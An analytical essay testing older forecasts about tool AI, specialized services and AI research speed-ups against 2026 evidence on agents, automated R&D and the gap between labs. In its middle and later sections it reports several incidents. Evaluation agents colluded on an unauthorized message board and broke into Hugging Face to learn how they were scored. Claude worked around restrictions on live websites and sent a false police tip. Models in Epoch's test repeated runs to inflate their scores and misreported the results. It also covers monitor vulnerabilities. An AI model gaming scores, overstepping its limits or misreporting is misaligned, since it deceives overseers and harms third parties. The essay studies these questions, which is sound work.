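Anthropic divides Claude conversations into "augmented" ones, where a person and the model work together, and "automated" ones, where the person hands over the task. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business use through its programming interface was automated, compared with about 50 percent of use in its chat app. In November, 52 percent of conversations in the app were augmented and 45 percent were automated, according to the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index (Anthropic 2026). The trade publication PPC Land reported that the augmented share had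 risen to 53 percent by February 2026.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by whether the system itself acts or leaves that to a person, so a tool can automate a task. Someone who hands over a whole translation has automated it, even though the model only returns text. PPC Land gives the example of systems that monitor market positions and propose investments with hardly any human involvement. Karnofsky would have called such a system a tool if a trader still decides whether to buy. The roughly half of app use that is automated therefore can't all be counted against the tool claim. The app's figures also leave out Claude Code, which accounts for much of the use in which the model itself acts.

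Anthropic (2026) addressed part of this problem in its June 2026 edition. It reported that most use of Claude had been conversation a year earlier, but that sessions "now increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks". Anthropic used an AI classifier to rate how much Claude decided for itself in each session, from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork combined for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and 0.37 points higher on average across all sessions. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating a larger share of the same work. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

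When Anthropic compared only sessions that ran on its Sonnet models, the gap narrowed to 0.26 points. This supports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's point that the same model can be more or less autonomous depending on the product around it.

OpenAI's users have moved in the same direction. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest among people outside its original audience of software developers. More than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Inside OpenAI, Codex largely replaced ChatGPT for business use, though adoption elsewhere was lower and less even.

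These figures come from companies that sell agents, and their own employees are not typical customers. But the companies also describe a practical obstacle to using advanced AI as Karnofsky imagined. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents produced. Karnofsky's user looks at the proposed route before driving, but nobody can review thousands of small decisions a day that way. Anthropic's employees instead built tools to keep track of what the agents were doing.

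Karnofsky's tool claim failed because it was about advanced AI, and developers now routinely release their most capable models as agents. Customers also use them as agents. Opus, the more capable line of Claude models, handled 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. The claim did describe the years from 2020 to 2024 fairly well, and people still ask for plenty of advice. Explanations and guidance made up 28 percent of Claude's chat and Cowork conversations in the June edition.

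Karnofsky's remark that connecting a tool so that it acts by itself would be "neither easy nor tempting" was more clearly wrong. METR tests a new model as an agent by putting it in a "scaffold", a program that gives the model tools and manages the loop between its outputs and their results. Companies sell similar programs ready-made, and the growth of Codex shows how tempting it is to use models this way. Branwen's prediction that agents would be more economically valuable than tools has held up much better, whether or not acting also makes a model more intelligent.

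People have kept some decisions for themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a company whose researchers use agents all day, but people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. This fits Drexler's forecast that leaders would give up tactical decisions and keep strategic ones. It doesn't support Karnofsky's forecast, because a tool in his sense leaves the tactical decisions to people as well.

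### Non-agent AI as a choice

People who still want AI without agency no longer argue that it will be the default. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) because they saw the leading companies concentrating on general agents. They proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories, giving a probability rather than a single confident answer.

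Karnofsky's tool was one step short of an agent, whereas Scientist AI would try to describe how the world works and would have no aim of its own. Tallinn's objection still applies, since someone could ask Scientist AI which action is most likely to succeed and connect the answer to a program that acts. Bengio and colleagues also suggested using Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would be useful only if agents already exist. It would estimate whether an agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

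Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published *Keep the Future Human* in 2025. Aguirre thinks the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants society to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. To prevent such systems, Aguirre proposed legal limits on the computing power developers may use and strict liability for anyone who builds one.

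Karnofsky had treated the builder of an agent as an exception, whereas Aguirre proposes legal limits because he assumes that ordinary competition will produce agents unless governments intervene. Events since 2020 count against the forecast, but they don't settle whether the advice is good.

### What developers build and customers buy

Drexler's weak-incentive claim was that there would be no compelling practical reason to build general, self-modifying agents. Customers do pay for general agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), some of OpenAI's own researchers run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around it. The interviewees were existing customers,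 so the interviews don't show how many other companies saw no point in using Claude.

Drexler has a good defense against this evidence, because his claim was only about general agents that also rewrite themselves. He expected plenty of agents, and in the abstract of his 2019 report he called them "a class of service-providing products". Someone who asks Codex to repair a program gives it a bounded job that ends when the program works. In Drexler's terms that is a service, even though the system plans and acts for hours.

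Today's leading agents are general and pursue goals for the length of a job, but they don't redesign the networks they run on. Developers train and release a model, and customers use it without changing its parameters. An agent may save notes or write new programs for its own use, but no major developer sells one that redesigns its own network.

The defense supports Drexler's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. One heading in his report reads "Providing diverse AI services calls for diverse AI capabilities", and he expected customers to get what they wanted from a pool of different systems. In practice they get it from a few general agents. Lawyers at OpenAI use the same Codex as its programmers, and Johnston and colleagues found that the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. The practical motive for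 making agents general turned out to be strong, and only the motive for making them self-modifying has remained weak.

Even that motive may be getting stronger. OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would work under human supervision and enable "iterative improvements". It gives practical reasons, such as making advanced intelligence cheaper and helping to solve safety problems, but adds that these don't necessarily mean people should pursue rapid self-improvement. Drexler could reasonably call a supervised AI researcher another service, since people would decide what to train and whether to release it. But a system that designs its own successor, with people approving each version, is much closer to a self-modifying agent than a translation service is. If people began to approve every version automatically, the system would be hard to distinguish from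 a self-modifying agent.

The weak-incentive claim held in part. Drexler deserves credit for being less wrong about 2026 than someone who expected companies to be competing by using self-rewriting agents by now. But much less of the claim held than a reader who doesn't know his definition would infer from the heading of his section 12, "AGI agents offer no compelling value". The result of McCluskey's test, whether developers have to give their systems broad goals to compete, also counts against him, because customers are asking agents to do longer and longer pieces of work.

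### Agents outside their assigned tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

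Anthropic described less dramatic cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) covered a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

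These incidents appear to directly refute Drexler's claim that systems optimized for bounded tasks will not pursue anything outside them. A defender can reply that the OpenAI agents were still pursuing their task, which was to pass a test, and that they attacked Hugging Face because doing so might help them pass. This behavior does not resemble the daydreams of world domination that Drexler thought optimization would eliminate.

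The reply is right about the agents' aims, but it makes the claim much less reassuring. Hugging Face's staff had to deal with the same break-in whether the agents wanted power or a better score. One of Shah's readers had warned in 2019 that a limited goal does not limit the means used to reach it. Restrictions are also part of a task. If a company asks an accountant to reduce its tax bill, forging receipts is outside the assignment even if it lowers the bill.

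A better argument for Drexler is that nobody had narrowly optimized these agents. They ran on general models that developers had trained on a very wide range of material and then assigned to a limited job. Drexler's claim was about optimizing the system itself for the job, and he wrote in a section 8 heading that strong external optimization "can strongly constrain internal capabilities". A translation model that has learned only to turn one text into another can't break into a website, even if that would improve its score.

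A system trained on one narrow task can still take shortcuts to its reward. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes a system that OpenAI trained on a single boat-racing video game, with points as the reward. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets again and again. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players. It did no harm because it could only steer a boat in a game, not because of how strongly it was optimized.

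That protection isn't available for every limited task. An agent optimized only for testing computer security would still have to know how to break into computers. Drexler had other safeguards in mind for such systems, including restrictions on the information and resources that cross their boundaries. In the Hugging Face case, the boundaries failed. He argued in section 20 that collusion among AI systems is "fragile and easily disrupted". He was writing about systems that only answer questions, so the message board doesn't refute him, but it is a reason not to extend his confidence to agents.

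The bounded-task claim held in part. Specialized systems that only produce text or predictions have given little reason to doubt it. But the claim assumes that a system's abilities are limited, and the agents that companies now deploy most widely don't meet that condition, because developers build them by giving a general model a limited assignment. Drexler's argument for safety therefore depended on his forecast of specialization, and when that forecast failed, the argument no longer covered the systems for which it was most needed.

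## How AI systems are now built and improved

Drexler forecast that AI would speed up its own development by automating research tasks. This doesn't depend on his forecast that AI would be specialized. In the heading of section 1.4, he wrote that self-transforming agents have "no natural role" in this process. He could be right about that even if researchers used general models instead of the specialized tools he expected.

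Developers now make a model in two main stages. They first train a network to predict text, then post-train this base model to make it a useful assistant. Both stages involve a lot of routine work, such as preparing data, writing software, running experiments and watching for training runs that go wrong, and AI now does much of it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do the whole second stage themselves, with ten hours on a single chip.

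### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed outside study of the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

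Anthropic tracks its models with an index of benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other developers might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

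METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and everything else about 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

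Outsiders can't check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR saw this evidence and reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The finding that progress has sped up is more secure than the figure of 1.9. One reason to take it seriously is that it surprised the people who produced it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

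Programming records are consistent with this. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Even if a researcher's output doubles, models do not necessarily improve twice as fast, because experiments still need computing power.

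OpenAI has automated some research jobs much more fully than others. Udinmwen reported that the company's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and handled 79 percent of checks on training runs. They failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference, or running a trained model.

### Engineering and invention

Speeding up researchers is easier than replacing them. In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a test of whether two general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could invent a better way to post-train a model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their inventions with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

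On a generous reading, Sol's invention achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training down. When Epoch allowed for the extra time, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that gain seemed to come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's invention brought no improvement, although Fable 5 reported one.

Epoch then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably read the paper on the human method during training. Neither matched it. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but stopped after several bad results. Coming up with the idea was therefore not the only obstacle.

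Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when data has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they had been submitted to a leading conference.

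The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human researchers, but dropped them after small, badly designed tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

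The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsh. Two papers are also a very small sample. But a run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

Agents do much better when success is easy to measure. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples. In the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher project, agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. The strong model's test scores showed whether an idea worked, and the agents beat human experts in a limited comparison. In work by the company Prime Intellect, agents also beat a human baseline at making a small language model train faster. But Prime Intellect found that no run produced a fundamentally new method in a round of experiments with newer models.

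An agent with a measurable goal can try many variations and keep whatever works, but on an open question it has to decide what would count as an answer and notice when an approach has failed. This difference explains how Anthropic could be developing models twice as fast even though agents write poor papers, since the agents do the engineering and people choose the questions. METR likewise found that AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

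Drexler predicted this division of work in 2019. He wrote that basic innovations would depend on human insight for some time, while people would do less of the technical implementation.

### The verdict on research automation

Drexler's claim about research automation held. AI is speeding up its own development by taking over research tasks at companies that train and test each new model, not by rewriting itself. Yudkowsky also expected AI to accelerate AI research, so Drexler deserves special credit only for predicting how it would happen. The process takes a large staff, enormous training runs and years of gradual automation, which would have surprised someone who expected a single program to redesign itself in private.

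Some research agents modify themselves. Kirgis and colleagues list one project, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents alter their own code and the ones that score best on programming tests are kept. These agents change the software around a language model but not the model's neural network, and parts of the selection process stay fixed.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced something closer to self-improvement, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Sol had worked from a fairly vague prompt. Sol's contribution is hard to judge because, as Kirgis and colleagues noticed, OpenAI left it out of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), an 81-page document that describes the models' safety tests. The system card puts all the GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

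Training a smaller model is also much easier than designing a better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says no system can do this yet. Even such a system would fit Drexler's account better than Yudkowsky's if the old model stayed unchanged and people could test the new one before using it.

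Drexler was wrong to expect that the AI tools used in AI research would stay specialized. In 2017, each tool did one kind of job, such as designing the layout of a neural network. By 2026, the main tools were Claude and GPT models, which also draft contracts and answer medical questions. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a single general model read the literature, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

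Researchers now rely on general models for nearly all automated research, so its success is no evidence for specialization. In the heading of section 10.2, Drexler claimed only that automated research "can" use specialized tools, which may be true. But he offered those tools as a reason to think that nobody would need general systems for the work.

### A team of identical agents

Even with general models, developers could build powerful systems by combining parts, as Drexler expected. In section 17.5, he wrote that broad capabilities are "best built by composing well-focused competencies". Teams of AI agents look like a good example because they divide a large job among several agents.

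One of the best-documented teams worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Before a computer can check such a proof, someone has to "formalize" it by rewriting every step in a programming language such as Lean. Mathematicians began doing this in 2024 and expected it to take years.

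Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's agents finished the job first:

1. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, set Claude to work on the formalization to see whether it could make any progress.
2. Dozens of agents worked on it, largely without human help. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, or about 2,700 a day.
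3. Lean, which is an ordinary program and not an AI, checked the proofs. It accepts a theorem only if every step follows from what came before.
4. After 11 days the agents had a complete proof, and Anthropic sent it to Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who had started the 2024 project. Buzzard called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement".

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) states that the agents all ran the same internal research model, which was roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, so they were not different specialists. In November, Anthropic repeated the work with 1,000 agents that ran an early version of Fable 5.2 and had general tools and a shared database. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), this took 30 hours, about a ninth of the time the first team needed, though the new team had a better model as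 well as far more agents.

The Fermat agents divided the work but had the same knowledge, so any of them could in principle have done any other's job. In the company that Drexler imagined, by contrast, the chemist and the accountant work separately because neither could do the other's job. Anthropic used many agents because the work was too large for one to finish quickly. If an agent's role changes, a developer can write new instructions instead of training a new system.

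Drexler also wrote, in section 15.5, that structure comes from "composing components, not partitioning unitary systems". The Fermat team fits neither description well, because its structure came from copying one system many times and giving each copy part of the work.

The members of a team of copies may all make the same mistakes, a weakness that a team of different specialists would not have. Lean protected the Fermat team from this, but most work has no equivalent. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, another copy of the same model reviewed the agents' drafts. It raised many of the criticisms that human experts later made and never recommended acceptance. That is encouraging, but both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the copy recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper.

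Drexler's picture is more accurate about how agents interact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools, each taking a well-defined request and returning a well-defined result. They do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. An agent that answers a defined request from another agent is providing a service in Drexler's sense, even if both run on the same model.

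Protein design comes closest to the pool of specialists Drexler had in mind. Claude has designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target by running open-source models that other researchers had built to design proteins or predict their shapes. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that a general research model then rewrote the code of more than 30 such specialized models in just under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. The general model evidently benefits from the specialized models, which remain separate systems, but it also chooses among them, interprets their output and improves them. It can do much of the engineers' work, which takes more knowledge than the small part of the specialists' expertise that Drexler's coordinator needed.

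The forecast that advanced AI would consist of separate components was partly right. Today's systems combine models with databases, programs that check their work, and other copies of the same model, and some include specialized models. The example of separate components for vision and planning has held up poorly, because a single Claude model now interprets images, plans and writes code. Most of the other components are built around a general model, and combining specialized models adds much less to a system's ability than predicted.

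### Ordinary software and models of approval

Two of Drexler's smaller forecasts did well. One was that neural networks would use ordinary software. A language model only produces text, but it can do this by writing a request in an agreed format that names a program and its input. The surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model continues.

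The Fermat agents used Lean in this way, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues operated a whole Linux computer, including its web browser and an email account. These agents ran into frequent technical obstacles and overcame all but one, a bug in the software that ran them. The forecast was correct, and tool use also explains part of what general models can do, because a model that can run a calculator or a proof checker doesn't have to be perfectly reliable at arithmetic or logic itself.

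Drexler's other successful forecast was that machine learning could produce broad models of what people approve of. Developers now routinely build such models. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a network on many such choices until it can predict which answer a person would prefer. They then train a general model to write answers that the network scores highly. Some developers skip the separate network and train the general model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

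AI has also taken over some of the judging. Slides from the RLHF Book, a textbook on training with human feedback, include a recipe in which 22 models write answers and GPT-4o, a general model, picks the best ones for another model to learn from. This can work because GPT-4o has learned a lot about what people like. General models learn from much the same kinds of text that Drexler suggested for training a model of human approval.

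Drexler correctly forecast that such models would be important. His critics could have accepted that forecast too, so its success is only weak evidence for his view over theirs.

He also hoped that models of approval would make AI safer, but they can do so only if they influence what a system does. A system can evidently predict that people would object to something and do it anyway. In Epoch's test, Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both recognized in their transcripts that this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its final report barely mentioned the practice.

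### Will the speed-up continue?

Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and further progress is becoming harder to measure because models are approaching the top scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, quoted by Mowshowitz, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and possibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

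Such dates depend on how much of AI research is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress comes from new ideas and how much from steadily improving a measurable score. If most of it comes from measurable improvements, agents could speed up research much more without getting any better at judging ideas. If new ideas are essential, human researchers will limit the pace until agents get better at judging them. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far the automation could go, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

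The evidence against full automation may also become outdated quickly. Apart from two models that had probably seen the answer, those tested by Epoch and Kirgis et al. came out before the end of July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

### Can people oversee research from outside the loop?

Drexler argued in section 24 that human oversight need not slow down automated research. People could guide and monitor the work from "outside the central AI R&D loop", without approving every step.

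The Fermat project shows that this can work. Nobody had to read the project's 13 million lines of Lean, because a small, trusted program could check them. People still had to confirm that the final theorem was the one Fermat had stated, which is a much smaller job.

Epoch's experience was much less reassuring. The models exaggerated their results in their reports and presented old methods as new, so the staff had to check everything themselves. A supervisor who had read only the reports would have believed both models had succeeded. People overseeing agents from outside the loop need a trustworthy measure of success, and such measures are scarcest in open-ended research, where agents also perform worst.

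Drexler expected AI to help with the monitoring, and companies do use automated systems to watch their agents. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use.

Oversight also has to keep up with the research. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research, and its August 2026 report on those risks covered the models it had on July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger of a catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published its review on November 5, almost four months after July 15. At twice the old pace, Anthropic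 would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. It is too early to judge Drexler's expectation about oversight, because people still direct most of the research and no company has yet had to oversee research that runs without them.

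## How progress spread between AI companies

Hanson's distributed-growth claim was that no AI project would get far ahead of the others, because gains would come from many small innovations that spread between projects. But a company whose models speed up its own research could leave its rivals behind. Industry records can show whether innovations have spread and whether any company has gotten far ahead, but it is harder to tell whether the innovations were small.

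### Designs converged

In 2008, Yudkowsky compared AI projects to different species because they had so little in common, while Hanson expected them to settle on one design, as carmakers had. Hanson was right, as nearly all the leading systems are now neural networks, most of them transformers. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and within two years OpenAI had built GPT-2 on it. A shared design also lets one improvement help many kinds of system. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that a better transformer is useful for recognizing speech and images as well as for modelling language.

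Later methods spread faster. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 but did not publish the training method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and described its training in a paper. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1's lag behind the first closed model with an equal score at 130 days. Agents spread in much the same way. OpenAI's Operator came three months after Anthropic's computer-use preview, and OpenAI's Codex came two months after Anthropic's Claude Code.

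Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model, which makes it possible to date such matches.

| Model | Score | Rival at the same level or higher | Score | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | 147.3 | xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 | 84 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.5 | 103 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 153.7 | 23 |
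| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 156.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 157.7 | 14 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so the order within a pair could be wrong. The shortest intervals are too short for one company to have copied the other. OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.4 Pro long before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the two companies already knew much the same methods.

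### Models that learn from other models

Sharing a method is easier than sharing what a model has learned. Yudkowsky expected AIs to store knowledge in such different ways that it would take immense work "just to set up a language in which they could communicate".

He may have been partly right about how AIs store knowledge. Developers can average the parameters of two image generators and get a sensible mixture, but the two models in the example from *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* had the same architecture and training data. He missed that AIs could pass on knowledge in human language. NVIDIA's researchers trained their programming-contest models on solutions that models from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Z.ai, had written. The new models could learn a sorting algorithm from the text, so nobody had to work out how the older models represented it.

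Some companies share everything a model has learned by publishing its parameters, or "weights", so that anyone with enough computers can run or modify it. They often do this for commercial reasons. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and had to stop taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. By releasing the weights, Moonshot could let other companies run the model on their own machines (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

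OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private, while their followers publish theirs. Developers cooperate less than Hanson imagined, but this sharing still helps followers catch up. His forecast that designs would converge and projects would share improvements held. It counts in his favor over Yudkowsky, who had given reasons to expect the opposite.

### How far ahead the leaders are

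The gap between closed and open-weight models is a useful measure of how quickly an advance becomes available to everyone. Raschka calculates it by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as a given open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

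The lag was shorter, at 64 days, when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in its earlier analysis. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably more reliable, and three months is likely an underestimate.

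The leading closed developers have similar scores. In Epoch AI's figures for spring 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1, and the uncertainty ranges all overlap. OpenAI and Google had swapped first place four times between November 2025 and March 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives October scores on a different index: 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

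These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic's first Fermat team ran on an unreleased model. A company could therefore be further ahead than its products suggest. But by late 2026, no company had turned a private lead into a large and lasting public one.

### Hanson's citation test

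Rivals might have stayed close because each advance was small, as Hanson expected, or because large advances spread quickly. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that played better without human knowledge of Go, as evidence that AI advances in big jumps. Hanson replied in 2018 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that if a few big advances dominated machine learning, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations.

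The test divides each paper's citations by the average for papers published in the same field and year. A paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 10 gets a value of 5, and so does a paper with 10 citations in a field that averages 2. Hanson cited an article in *Science* reporting that these values follow the same curve in most disciplines. A lumpier field should depart from that curve, with a few papers much further above the average. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields, and thought that even five unusual years would be visible.

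He didn't run the comparison on machine-learning papers in the post, and in the 2019 interview with AI Impacts he gave only the general result for all fields.

Citations in computer science are quite uneven. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) found that the most cited 7 percent of articles received more than half of all citations, and the most cited half received 95 percent. Hanson's prediction was about whether one field is more uneven than others, so these figures don't contradict it. But they are hard to reconcile with his remark that the top papers account for a fairly small share, unless he meant a very small number of papers.

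The field has grown so much that recent years are hard to compare with earlier ones. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), a study of seven AI conferences over ten years, notes that a growing conference may acquire a longer tail of papers, which can raise its total citations without improving the typical paper. Citations could therefore become more uneven even if a few large advances did not account for more of the progress in research.

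Citations may also be the wrong thing to measure, because smooth research can have a sudden result. One reader of Overcoming Bias gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. None of the many small improvements that went into it produced an explosion alone, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons. Hanson conceded in an update that citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field rather than on its absolute size, though he thought this unlikely. Every field would then have the same citation curve, however lumpy its progress was.

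Another reader objected that companies would keep their most important advances secret, so nobody could cite them. The reply was that people who called recent progress lumpy were pointing to published results. That was a good answer in 2018, but it is weaker now that so much of the leading work happens inside companies. For example, Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping its competitors.

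The test hasn't settled how large AI's advances were. The transformer is more direct evidence, and it looks like a large advance, since so many later systems depend on it. Yet Google, where it originated, did not pull far ahead of its rivals, because it had published the design and they could use it. When innovations spread quickly, projects can stay at similar levels even if the innovations are large, so the absence of a runaway leader doesn't show that Hanson was right to expect small ones.

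### A base model as one large lump

Barnett argued in 2023 that a base model is itself a "lump", a single large gain in general ability. Barnett reasoned that once a developer has trained such a model, adapting it to each new task costs little, so the economy could go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. Barnett considered this the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

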